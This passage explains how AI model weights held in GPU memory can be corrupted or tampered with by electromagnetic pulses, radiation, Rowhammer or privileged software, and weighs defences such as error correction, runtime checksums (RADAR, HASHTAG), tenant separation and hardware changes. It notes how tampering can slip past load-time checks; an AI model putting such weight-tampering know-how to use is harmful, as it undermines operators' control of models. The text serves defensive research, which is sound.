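Error-correcting memory is designed for isolated flips, which account for most ordinary errors, and it fails when many errors fall close together. The chip in the electromagnetic study had no error correction, and a pulse at its most sensitive spot changed about 15% of the bytes. That would average 2.4 damaged bytes in every 16-byte group, while the code on the GDDR6 cards can repair only a single bit. Error correction on those cards also takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

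Error-correcting memory also cannot detect a harmful change made by software. Whenever a program writes to memory, the hardware calculates new check bits to match the new data, so an altered weight passes the error check just as the original did.

Integrity checks compare a model's weights with a record made earlier. This works well because a finished model's weights should never change during use. Many operators catch corrupted or altered files by verifying a model's file before loading it. However, a privileged component can change the weights in memory after this check, according to Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

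Repeating the check while the model runs closes part of the gap. RADAR, a defence described in *The Weight of a Bit*, stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights. For ResNet-18 it needs 5.6 KB, or one checksum for about every 500 weights. It detects 96.1% of attacks and adds about 1% to the computation. A related method, HASHTAG, uses cryptographic hashes, which are much harder to evade than a 2-bit checksum. Such checks could detect weights changed by radiation, a pulse or a Rowhammer attack, but the operator then needs a clean copy to reload. They offer little protection against an attacker who controls the machine and can alter the checking program or its stored values, unless the check runs somewhere the attacker can't reach.

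Lin and colleagues recommend restricting untrusted programs and separating tenants, so that customers who don't trust one another never share a card. Separation prevents one customer from attacking another's model through a shared card, but it doesn't protect against radiation, defective memory or a harmful program that customers have installed on their own card. It also raises costs for cloud companies that sell time on shared cards.

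Changes to the memory itself could remove more of the risk. Lin and colleagues suggest codes that can repair several wrong bits, and memory that counts how often a program activates each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Stronger codes would take more storage and bandwidth. These changes require new hardware, so owners of the affected cards have to rely on the other protections.
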